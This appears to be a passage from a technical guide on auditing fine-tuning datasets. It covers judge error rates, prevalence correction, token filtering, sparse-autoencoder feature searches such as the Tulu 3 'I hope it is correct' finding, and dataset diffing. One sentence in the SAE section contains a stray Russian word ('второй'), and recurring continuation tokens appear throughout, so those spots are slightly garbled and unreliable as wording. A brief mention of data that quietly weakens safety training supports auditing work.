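| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 6.7% |

The more capable Pro model flagged examples less readily than Flash, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. Asking a judge to reason first does not reliably solve this problem. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves accuracy in safety and hallucination detection but can lower recall at the thresholds that matter most.

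Combining a probe with a language model may be the cheapest way to get good results. Kramár and colleagues ran a probe on every prompt and sent only those with middling scores, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

To validate a judge, people label some examples without seeing its scores, and the inspector computes the error rates for positives and negatives separately. Overall agreement is much less informative because it depends on how common the property is. Xiao and Aranguri's judge of harmful responses agreed with human labels 90.6% of the time, which is a good result if harmful and harmless responses are about equally common. If only one example in a thousand has the property, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with people 99.9% of the time.

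### Setting the threshold

Most scorers return a number, and the inspector decides how high it must be for an example to count. Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier at two thresholds for different purposes. They also report what would have happened at the threshold with the highest F1 on their development data. I calculated the precision in the middle row from the F1 score of 0.78.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
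|---|---|---|
| Low, to remove medical text | 99% | 45% |
| Highest F1 | 85% | about 72% |
| High, to select text to train against | 51% | 94% |

They used the low threshold for filtering because even a few medical documents can teach a model a lot. They used the high threshold to select documents for a training step that suppresses medical knowledge, where a non-medical document would do damage. The threshold with the highest F1 suits neither purpose, since it would leave 15% of medical documents in the data. O'Brien and colleagues went further and removed documents that their classifier scored at barely 0.01.

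The labelled examples used to set a threshold can't also provide a fair estimate of the error rates. The same applies after someone reads the mistakes on those examples and rewrites the rubric to fix them. In both cases, the error rates must be estimated on newly labelled examples.

### False positives and rare properties

Suppose a dataset has one million examples and 0.1% of them contain insecure code. A scorer has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

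- Of the 1,000 insecure examples, it flags 950.
- Of the 999,000 others, it flags 9,990.

The scorer flags 10,940 examples, but only 8.7% of them are insecure. Estimating prevalence from the raw count gives 1.09%, eleven times the true figure. A test on a balanced set would not reveal this problem, because the same scorer would have 99% precision if half the examples were insecure. To reach 50% precision on this dataset, its false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

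In Rosser and Lee's mixture, the judge ranked 163 of the 6,000 ordinary conversations in the top half, a false-positive rate of 2.7%. If 1% of the examples in a dataset were risky financial advice and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 27% of the examples it flagged would be risky financial advice.

### Recovering the true prevalence

If the error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the raw count. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. The expected share of flagged examples is

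$$p = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, the formula gives $(0.01094 - 0.01)/(0.95 - 0.01) = 0.001$, the correct prevalence. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and derives confidence intervals. The raw count is too high when the prevalence is below $f/(f + 1 - r)$, about 17% for this scorer, and too low when it is above that.

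The correction depends on error rates that nobody knows exactly. If the false-positive rate were 0.9%, the same count would imply a prevalence of 0.21%, twice as high. If it were 1.1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. A false-positive rate of 1% measured on 1,000 labelled negatives has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is too large for the correction to be useful here. Estimating the prevalence to within half its value would take about 170,000 labelled negatives. Labelling 15,000 random examples without using the scorer would give an equally precise estimate.

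For a rare property, it is better to label samples of the flagged and unflagged examples separately. Suppose someone reads 500 of the 10,940 flagged examples and finds 43 insecure ones. The flagged group then contains between about 700 and 1,200 insecure examples. If 3,000 random unflagged examples contain none, the unflagged group has at most about 1,000, with 95% confidence. Labeling 3,500 examples therefore gives an estimated total of roughly 700 to 2,200. Reading the examples also shows what kinds of mistakes the scorer makes.

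The formula works better for common properties. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 others. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, which is tolerable if a third of all pairs are similar. To compute confidence intervals, the study repeatedly resamples both whole papers and the error rates. With a fine-tuning dataset, one would resample whole sources instead of papers, because examples from one source tend to resemble each other. As a precaution with small samples, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) allows for some undetected errors even when a scorer missed none of the labelled positives.

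Low recall is also a problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator $r - f$ is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defects in conversations with transaction agents. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but this was almost no evidence of how many defects they contained.

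Researchers disagree about which estimator to use. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because, unlike some newer methods, it remains valid when the labelled set and the data being scored have different shares of positives. But it requires the scorer's error rates to be the same in both, and the figures for harmless security questions and ordinary coding prompts show how much error rates can differ. *Bias and Uncertainty* also considers the PPI++ estimator, which starts from the share of positives in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how often the scorer flags examples in the sample and in the full data. Someone inspecting a dataset can draw the labelled sample at random from it, so the main advantage of Rogan–Gladen matters little.

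### Removing whole examples or single tokens

Inspectors often count examples in order to remove them. Deleting a whole example is simple, but it also discards everything else the example would have taught. The egg answer that opens with "Great question!" contains perfectly good cooking times. Token filtering removes only the offending part from the training signal. In SFT, the loss for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

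$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for the rest. The model then gets no direct training to write "Great question!" but still learns the cooking times. It does see the compliment as context for the words that follow. To prevent that too, Rathi and Radford also tested replacing the flagged tokens with a placeholder.

Filtering tokens instead of whole documents can help when documents mix medical text with other text. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and those the classifier flagged were only about half medical, so removing documents either left much medical text in place or discarded a lot of other text. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, while reducing biology ability less.

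The method needs a scorer for individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used sparse-autoencoder features to label a sample, marking a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features. They then extended each mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" counted, not just "catheter". A small probe trained on these labels scored the full corpus. Probes trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse, so the method can also be used when examples are labelled but individual tokens are not.

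Token filtering suits properties confined to a short span, such as a stock phrase or a brand name. *Anatomy of Post-Training* found it less reliable for broad traits such as formality and overconfidence, which are spread over a whole answer. Filtering also cannot fix insecure code when the fault is a missing check on the user's input. There is no token to remove, so the inspector has to delete or rewrite the example.

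### What a count leaves out

Even a perfect count is not enough to predict what a particular model will learn. The model may learn nothing new from a common property, and removing examples that have it may change little. When Rosser and Lee filtered out the tenth of their data most associated with validating feelings, the model validated feelings as often as before.

Counting also gives each flagged example equal weight, though their effects on a model can differ, as they did with the bad career advice. Kowal and colleagues found the same in other harmful datasets. A graded rubric can record which advice is more reckless, but more reckless advice doesn't necessarily affect a particular model more.

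The examples that matter may not have the property being counted. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmless-looking instruction datasets contain examples that weaken a model's safety training. It finds them by measuring how examples shift a model's internal representations towards compliance. A correct count of unsafe texts in the same datasets could be zero.

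## Finding unexpected properties with sparse autoencoder features

Classifiers, probes and judges count properties that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is useful when nobody has thought of the property yet. It has a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, most with a short label, and a program can check every example against all of them in one pass. The inspector can then look for features that are surprisingly common, or that occur together for no obvious reason.

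### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a reader model's activations rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. An SAE learns to rewrite the activations $x$ for one token as a much longer list $h$ in which almost every entry is zero, and to reconstruct $x$ from it:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

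The matrix $W_{enc}$ and the constants $b_{enc}$ determine how strongly each feature is present, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction in the space of activations. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength.

Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a common way to train an SAE, which is to minimise

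$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features by adding up the entries of $h$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the второй term, the SAE could spread information over all its features, much as the reader does. The penalty usually makes the loss lowest when a pattern that recurs in many texts has a feature of its own. Nobody specifies these patterns in advance. Some other SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $h$.

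Jiang and colleagues mainly used an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire trained it on activations from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, using text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. The SAE has 65,536 features, of which an average of 121 are active on any one token.

### Labels and tags

Training a sparse autoencoder produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To label one, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten texts that activate the feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten that don't, and ask it for the most specific property that only the activating texts share. Goodfire checks each of its labels by giving a language model the label, one text that activates the feature and one that doesn't. The label's score is how often the model correctly picks the activating text.

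The SAE works on tokens, but an inspector usually wants to describe whole examples. Jiang and colleagues take the highest activation of each feature across the text:

$$v_i = \max_t h_{t,i}$$

Here $h_{t,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$. Every text now has a vector of the same length, however many tokens it contains. Replacing each positive entry with 1 turns the vector into yes-or-no tags. The answer that opens with "Great question!" and explains how long to boil an egg might get tags for compliments, cooking and lengths of time.

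As with probes, taking the maximum detects a single compliment in a long answer, but long texts get more tags. A text also gets the same tag whether it contains one compliment or twenty. Jiang and colleagues analysed only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of Goodfire's service. Yan and colleagues split their much longer Diplomacy games into overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, starting a new window every 512 tokens.

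The share of examples with a tag gives a rough estimate of how common the property is. Inspectors can also compare these shares between two datasets, or look for tags that occur together within one.

### Searching for odd correlations

Suppose that responses about tax law in a dataset often contain emojis. Neither property is remarkable alone, and both might be too rare to appear in an overview. To find such pairs, Jiang and colleagues use normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two features occur in the same text with how often they would do so by chance:

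$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

$P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares of texts with each feature, and $P(i,j)$ is the share with both. The result is 0 if the features are independent, 1 if they only occur together, and −1 if they never occur together.

Suppose 2% of the examples have the emoji feature, 1% have the tax feature and 0.8% have both. If the features were independent, 0.02% would have both, so the pair is 40 times as common as expected. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, that would be 80 examples instead of two. The score is $\ln 40 / (-\ln 0.008) = 3.69/4.83$, or about 0.76.

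A simpler measure is the share of tax examples that contain emojis, which is 80% here, but that share would also be high if nearly every example in the dataset contained emojis. NPMI corrects for this. However, two features that each occur only once, in the same example, get a perfect NPMI score of 1, so the search has to ignore features below some minimum frequency.

Most high-scoring pairs are uninteresting because the two features are obviously related. For example, texts that mention dogs also mention pets. Jiang and colleagues therefore embed the labels and keep only pairs whose labels have low similarity, such as below 0.2. They use a language model to discard features whose labels describe only grammar or generic formatting. They also remove pairs whose features are active mostly on the same or neighbouring tokens, since these features often represent the same thing under different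 labels.

These filters could remove something an inspector wants to find. For example, a model can learn the formatting habit of ending every sentence with an exclamation mark. Some filtering is still necessary, because 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations will be accidental, so each candidate is worth checking on examples the search did not use.

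### Planted and real correlations

Jiang and colleagues first tested the search by planting ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers and code. The planted texts included the same kinds of Croatian and baseball texts as in their larger test of language models, plus conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The feature search recovered all the planted correlations, while a language model given all the texts at once found them only some of the time. The model's answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts, even at the temperature setting meant to make answers repeatable.

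In a corpus of 10,000 texts, the feature search recovered planted correlations even when only ten texts (0.1%) contained them. The language model had found almost nothing at 0.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the feature search, though. The language model could name at most ten correlations per thousand texts, while the feature search had no such limit. The researchers also knew what they had planted and used keywords to pick out the relevant pairs. For the Croatian texts, they accepted labels containing "Croatian", "Russian" or "Slavic". Someone without that knowledge would have to notice the pair in a longer list and read the texts to find out that the language was Croatian.

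On real data, a language-model judge checked whether the two properties really occurred together. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language occurred with features for race, gender and religion. In 5,000 texts from the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred with software features, and biographical features occurred with features for lists of categories. Reading the texts explained both Pile correlations. The Pile contains many pages from Stack Exchange, where programmers answer each other's questions, and from Wikipedia, where biographies end with a list of categories. An odd correlation in a fine-tuning dataset may likewise only mean that some of the examples come from one source.

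Checking showed that the correlations from the feature search were generally stronger than those a language model proposed. Some of the language model's proposals failed completely. For example, it suggested that comments criticising media bias also discussed Russian interference in elections, but no comment in the sample used for checking did both. However, the feature search had selected pairs for their high scores, while the language model was told to report pairs even if they occurred in only a few texts. A difference in average strength was therefore likely, and it doesn't show which list would be more useful to an inspector.

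### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from the supervised fine-tuning data for Tulu 3, a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. They tagged prompts and responses separately, then searched for prompt features that were correlated with unexpected response features. Prompt features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) were correlated with response features for "hope".

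The labels alone made little sense. When the researchers read the examples, they found that many responses to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The sentence came from a formatting instruction that the Tulu team had given to the model that wrote these responses. It is unclear whether the team wanted Tulu 3 to learn it.

A language model had also searched the same 10,000 examples, in batches of 1,000, but its 100 hypotheses did not include this one. A typical hypothesis was that multi-step math word problems receive step-by-step solutions, which is true but obvious without a search.

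Jiang and colleagues then compared groups of examples to see what else the prompts with this sentence had in common, and found five candidate triggers. To find out which of these the model had learned, they generated new math and coding problems. Some problems had several numbered parts and others only one, sometimes with the information in a list. Some described a named or unnamed character, and others had no character.

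Tulu 3 had learned to write the sentence, and was most likely to do so when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It was less likely to when a problem had one part and no character. This pattern partly held even for coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, never wrote the sentence.

The comparison with Meta's model makes it likely that Tulu 3 learned the sentence during fine-tuning, since the two models share their pretraining. Retraining without the sentence would test this more directly. The new prompts also showed that the model had connected the sentence with the form of a problem as well as its subject, which even a perfect count of the sentence could not have shown. A keyword search could have counted the sentence in seconds, but someone would first have had to know to look for it.

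### Clustering and searching by selected features

Labels also let an inspector choose which properties should determine whether two texts are similar. This addresses the problem that general-purpose embeddings group texts by topic. Jiang and colleagues keep only the features whose labels resemble a phrase such as "step by step reasoning", and compare the sets of tags $A$ and $B$ of two texts using their Jaccard similarity:

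$$J(A,B) = \frac{\lvert A \cap B \rvert}{\lvert A \cup B \rvert}$$

The similarity between two texts is the number of tags they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Spectral clustering then treats the texts as a network with stronger links between more similar texts and divides it where the links are weak.

They applied this method to the 1,000 school mathematics solutions that ordinary embeddings had sorted into problems about money, time and objects. Using the 500 features closest to "step by step reasoning", they got three groups that differed in how the solutions were written. One used words like "First" and "Then", another connected its steps with "so" and "since", and the third went straight through the calculations.

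A judge given only the cluster descriptions assigned 75%, 55% and 73% of the solutions to their original groups, compared with 33% by chance. Two of the three topic clusters had scored above 90%, so the styles were less clearly separated than the topics. But in ordinary embedding space, the style groups were almost as scattered as random groups of solutions, so the usual method would probably not have found them.

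Selecting features isn't always necessary. With all features included, film descriptions grouped by their opening words, such as "A" or "An", or "The story of". This suggests that responses opening with "Great question!" could form a cluster even if their topics were unrelated.

The method failed on tweets that people had labelled by sentiment or emotion. Each feature counts equally, and an SAE may have many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise. The clusters can then separate different kinds of sadness before they separate sadness from surprise.

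An inspector can also search for texts that activate features with a given kind of label. When Jiang and colleagues searched for responses in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about corrupted memory, while the SAE features returned one that kept repeating a French phrase. They then compared features with a stronger version of embedding search, in which a language model first writes example phrases. They measured mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts come first. On chatbot responses, features scored 0.42 and embeddings 0.37, but on prompts, features scored 0.36 and embeddings 0.41.

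Results varied widely between the searches behind these averages. Features did far better at finding prompts that mix languages (0.81 against 0.24) but far worse at finding requests for jokes (0.44 against 0.86). Combining both rankings gave about 0.47 for prompts and 0.48 for responses, better than either method alone.

### Wrong labels and missed examples

A feature's label is a guess based on a small number of texts, and it may not fit the dataset under inspection. While studying role-play responses by OpenAI models, Jiang and colleagues found a feature labelled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena". When they relabelled it using those responses, the new description was about giving objects and settings human qualities. Someone who trusted the original label would have misunderstood what the models were doing.

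Labels are especially unreliable for features that are active on punctuation or special tokens. A model may store information about a whole sentence at its final full stop. Goodfire found that its labelling model tended to describe such features as being about the punctuation mark, and that they were often among those that most influenced the output of the model under study.

Relabelling the top candidates with examples from the dataset is therefore a sensible first step. The inspector can then turn each label into a definition and count the property with a judge or classifier. Jiang and colleagues randomly selected 100 features, all present in more than a tenth of the texts, and compared them with a judge's decisions. They found that a larger reader model gave more accurate features for chatbot responses but not for scientific abstracts or the Pile. Because they excluded rarer features,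 little can be inferred about those from this result.

A correctly labeled feature can still miss examples of its concept. One cause is feature absorption, in which more specific features represent part of the concept in place of the main feature. Suppose that an SAE has a feature for compliments and a more specific one for the phrase "Great question!". Because the phrase always contains a compliment, the SAE can represent both with the specific feature and avoid the training penalty for activating a second one. The general feature then stays inactive on responses that use the phrase, so its frequency understates how much flattery the dataset contains. Adding up the counts for related features helps if the inspector can find them all.

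Many features also follow wording more closely than meaning. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a feature that seems to detect a model changing its mind while reasoning but actually activates on the word "wait". It would flag "Please wait by the entrance" and miss "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". In a random sample of 1,000 features from an SAE trained on single tokens, only 17% represented a concept that a surface pattern could not explain.

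When Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens, that share rose to 35%. With the usual cue words removed, this SAE detected 66% of cases where a model changed course, compared with less than 5% for SAEs trained on single tokens. An SAE trained on longer spans may therefore be better for finding properties such as condescension or overconfidence, though a stock phrase is probably easier to find with one trained on single tokens.

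### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE can only reveal properties it has features for, and its features depend on its size and training text. Jiang and colleagues repeated their planted-correlation test with smaller reader models from Google's Gemma family. An SAE with about 16,000 features recovered none of the correlations, probably because it often had no relevant features. For example, none of its feature labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". SAEs with about 65,000 features recovered some of the correlations, but with much more noise.

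The text used to train the SAE matters too. Goodfire found that SAEs trained on web pages transferred poorly to chat. One possible reason is that chat models use special tokens, which web pages don't contain, to store information about how to respond. Training on a mix of chat and web text gave more varied features, but also more that were almost never active. An SAE trained on chatbot conversations is a reasonable choice for ordinary SFT data, but a riskier one for legal contracts or records of coding agents. If the search finds nothing unusual in such data, the SAE may lack suitable features. Planted examples can also reveal this, if no feature responds to them.

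### Features that change between training runs

Retraining an SAE with different random starting values produces a partly different set of features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs three times on the same data from a model with 70 million parameters. They called a feature stable if both other runs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 64% of features were stable when the SAE could use 64 features per token, 56% when it could use 128, and 3% when it could use 256. They also cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's earlier finding that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

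How much this matters depends on which features change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, a small, older model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them had little effect on how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. Their labels were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning a substring, such as part of a word, compared with 11% for stable features.

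However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so each SAE had captured similar information but divided it up differently. This suggests that common, meaningful properties will usually show up whichever run produced the dictionary. A rare quirk of wording may have its own feature in one dictionary but be split among several in another, so a correlation search could find it with the first and miss it with the second. Dataset inspectors hope to find such quirks, so repeating the search with another dictionary is worthwhile if one is available.

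Even a single dictionary contains clues to which features are stable. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-5 distinguished stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only explanations of what activates them.

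A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs activations well may still learn different features when trained on more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full version, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the full version. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. In another type of SAE, one feature in the small version was labeled "words related to medical topics", while a moderately similar feature in the full version had a label about mathematical expressions and code. An inspector could therefore reach different conclusions about the same dataset depending on which version they used.

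### Missing harmful features

The public dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used also lacks some features relevant to a safety audit, because Goodfire removed toxic features before releasing it. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3.5% of features were removed from this dictionary and 30% from the one for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, including dead features, which are never active. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes.

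Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features and suggest that the removal may explain the difference. But some 4,000 labels are missing, and 3.5% of the dictionary is only about 2,300 features, so there is probably another cause as well. Someone reading a list of labels won't notice the features that lack them.

After the removal, the dictionary still contained several features for offensive language, which the search of internet comments found. But a fine-tuning dataset with graphic criminal content could produce a list of tags that looks harmless, or one that includes only related subjects such as crime fiction. The absence of alarming tags is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe. McGrath and colleagues offer the complete dictionaries to safety researchers on request. An inspector without access to them should search for harmful content with a classifier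 or a judge instead.

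## Finding how two datasets differ

A dataset is often easier to inspect when compared with another one. A team may have an older version that produced a well-behaved model and a newer one that didn't, or a batch from an outside supplier and a batch it already trusts. A dataset diff lists the properties that are more frequent in one dataset than in the other. It omits properties that are equally common in both, so it can be short even when both datasets are huge.

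### Choosing and matching the reference

A diff between two versions of a dataset doesn't show what they have in common. If a tenth of the responses in both versions flatter the user, the diff won't show the flattery. Comparing either version with an unrelated dataset could reveal it, but along with many differences that nobody is looking for. For example, the Tulu 3 SFT data, one of two public fine-tuning datasets that *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares, has 939,344 examples from more than 20 sources, including multilingual conversations, code and refusals of harmful requests. A diff between this mixture and ordinary English chats would list foreign languages, code and refusals first, and flattery might be far down the list.

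The first step in comparing two versions of a dataset is to set aside the examples that are identical in both. Suppose that 5% of the new version consists of added examples, that 30% of these open with a compliment, and that no older example does. The share of examples that open with a compliment then differs by 1.5 percentage points between the whole versions, but by 30 points between the added examples and the old ones.

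A different mix of prompts can also create differences in the responses. Suppose that coding prompts make up 80% of dataset A and 20% of dataset B. In both, 10% of coding answers and 2% of other answers use numbered steps. The overall shares are 8.4% and 3.6%, although the answers to each kind of prompt are the same. The remedy is to compare within groups and average the results:

$$d = \sum_s w_s\,(p_{A,s} - p_{B,s})$$

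Here $p_{A,s}$ is the share of A's examples in group $s$ that have the property, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. In the example, $d$ is zero. Groups can combine the type of prompt with language, length and source. If there are too many combinations for each to contain enough examples, *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes tests that instead reweight the examples to account for these background differences.

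Matching the datasets for length is especially important with SAE features, because longer texts get more tags. Without matching, a dataset with longer answers can seem to have more of nearly everything. It is also best to standardise chat templates, system prompts and stray line breaks before the comparison.

But matching can also remove important differences. If the new responses are twice as long, the model may well learn to write longer answers, and a length-matched diff would leave that out. A table above the matched diff should therefore list differences in length, language, prompt type and template.

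The most closely matched comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, which is possible when developers have rewritten a dataset with a new teacher model (the model that writes the responses). The comparison still has to include the prompt. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that "Yes, you should do it" means different things after "Should I help my friend?" and "Should I hurt my friend?" They give the reader model the prompt as context for the response, but record features only on the response.

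### Comparing cluster shares

The simplest way to compare two datasets uses the same clustering method as an overview. The inspector embeds both datasets with the same model and clusters them together, because clustering them separately would produce groups that don't correspond. It then computes what share of each dataset falls into each cluster and sorts the clusters by the difference. For example, if a cluster about tax contains 3% of the new version of a dataset and 0.5% of the old one, the difference is 2.5 percentage points.

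Comparing datasets by their embeddings can miss differences other than topic, since embeddings mostly reflect topic. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) used a language model to sort samples from seven pretraining datasets into 13 themes. Three of the datasets, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, had been filtered in similar ways and had a similar mix of themes. Yet a small classifier correctly identified which of the three a text came from 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

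### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to turn such a classifier into a statistical test. The inspector takes an equal number of texts from each dataset, labels them by origin, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the remaining $n$ texts. If the datasets don't differ, this accuracy is approximately normally distributed around 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 1,000 held-out texts, that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be strong evidence of a difference.

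The classifier can use any difference it is able to learn, including ones that nobody thought of. But accuracy is a single number and doesn't reveal what the difference is. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the texts that the classifier assigns most confidently, or at the features it relies on. Another option is to remove one kind of information at a time. Mansour and Heckel did this with C4 and FineWeb:

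| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Reworded sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Original wording, without line breaks and list markers | 72.4% |
| Reworded, with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only, with a simpler classifier | 63.5% |

Two machine-learning researchers who studied examples from both datasets correctly identified the source of only 63% of the original texts. Much of the classifier's advantage came from formatting. An inspector who can tell two fine-tuning datasets apart with 87% accuracy may likewise have found little more than a difference in line breaks.

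An accuracy near 50% is also hard to interpret. Mansour and Heckel note that classification works poorly when two datasets draw on the same sources in different proportions. Suppose a feature is present in 4.0% of dataset A and 2.5% of dataset B, which are otherwise alike. The best strategy is to guess A when the feature is present and B when it isn't. This is right for 4.0% of the texts from A and 97.5% of the texts from B, or 50.75% overall. With 10,000 held-out texts, that is only 1.5 standard deviations above chance. The classifier test could easily miss this difference, though counting the feature directly would reveal it.

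### Proposing differences and checking them

Language models can describe in words how two datasets differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced a two-step method. First, GPT-3 read five texts from each dataset and proposed a difference between the datasets. Repeating this with other texts produced 60 proposals. A second model then checked each proposal on 400 random pairs, with one text from each dataset, by judging which text fitted the description better. Five texts can easily be untypical of their dataset, so the researchers also trained a classifier to tell the datasets apart and filled some of the GPT-3 prompts with texts it classified confidently.

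They tested the method on 54 text classification datasets, comparing the examples in one class with the rest. For 76% of the datasets, the best system's top five descriptions included one close to a human-written one. A smaller version of GPT-3, without fine-tuning or the checking step, did so for 7%. The method also found faults in training data. In a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, the contradictions contained "not" or "never" more often than other examples did, so a model could learn to rely on those words instead of comparing the sentences.

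A follow-up paper, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lets the user say what kind of difference matters. The researchers made pairs of datasets that differed in two ways, for example English texts about sports and French texts about art, and asked only about topic. GPT-4 found the right difference 27% of the time when it was given the goal and a second model checked its proposals. The rate was 15% without the goal, and 8% with the goal but no checking. Newer models would surely do better, but when datasets obviously differ in language, matching them on language is still safer than asking a model to ignore the difference.

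The same researchers showed the system only half of each dataset and had people check its findings on the other half. In reviews of a budget airline, the system estimated that complaints about legroom were 38 percentage points more common than in reviews of its parent airline. People put the difference at 16 points, and their estimates were also lower for the other four findings that the paper presents in detail. One likely reason is that the system made its estimates on the same half that had suggested the findings, and a difference that stands out in a sample is often partly due to chance. The checking model may also have applied the descriptions more loosely than people did.

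Current methods mostly compare the outputs of two models. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically shows a language model 20 pairs of responses to one kind of prompt, asks how they differ, and tests the answer blind on responses to other prompts. A fine-tuning dataset may need to be split by source or template as well as by prompt, since near-copies of the examples used to find a difference would make the test too easy.

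Kempf and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between two models' responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They replace the models' names with a placeholder before clustering these remarks, so that "A is longer" and "B is longer" fall in the same cluster. The language model then turns each cluster into one hypothesis. Kempf and colleagues discard clusters in which fewer than 65% of the remarks agree on which model shows the behaviour more. A judge tests the remaining hypotheses on 500 new prompts, seeing the responses in random order and not knowing which model is expected to show the behaviour more.

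They report two numbers for each hypothesis. Its frequency $f$ is the share of prompts where the judge sees the behaviour more strongly in one response than in the other, and its accuracy $a$ is how often that response comes from the expected model. A single score for the net difference combines them:

$$\Delta = f\,(2a - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the expected model, gets a score of 0.1. So does one that appears on every prompt but points to the expected model only 55% of the time. In a dataset, the first could be a trigger phrase and the second a slight change of tone, so it's better to report both how often the behaviour appears and how often it points to the expected model.

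### Ranking features by frequency

SAE features provide a ready-made list of possible differences. For each feature, Jiang and colleagues compute the share of texts in each dataset that have it and subtract one share from the other. They keep up to 200 features with the largest differences above 3 percentage points and relabel them using texts from the data. A language model merges overlapping features into at most ten hypotheses, and a judge checks every text for each hypothesised property.

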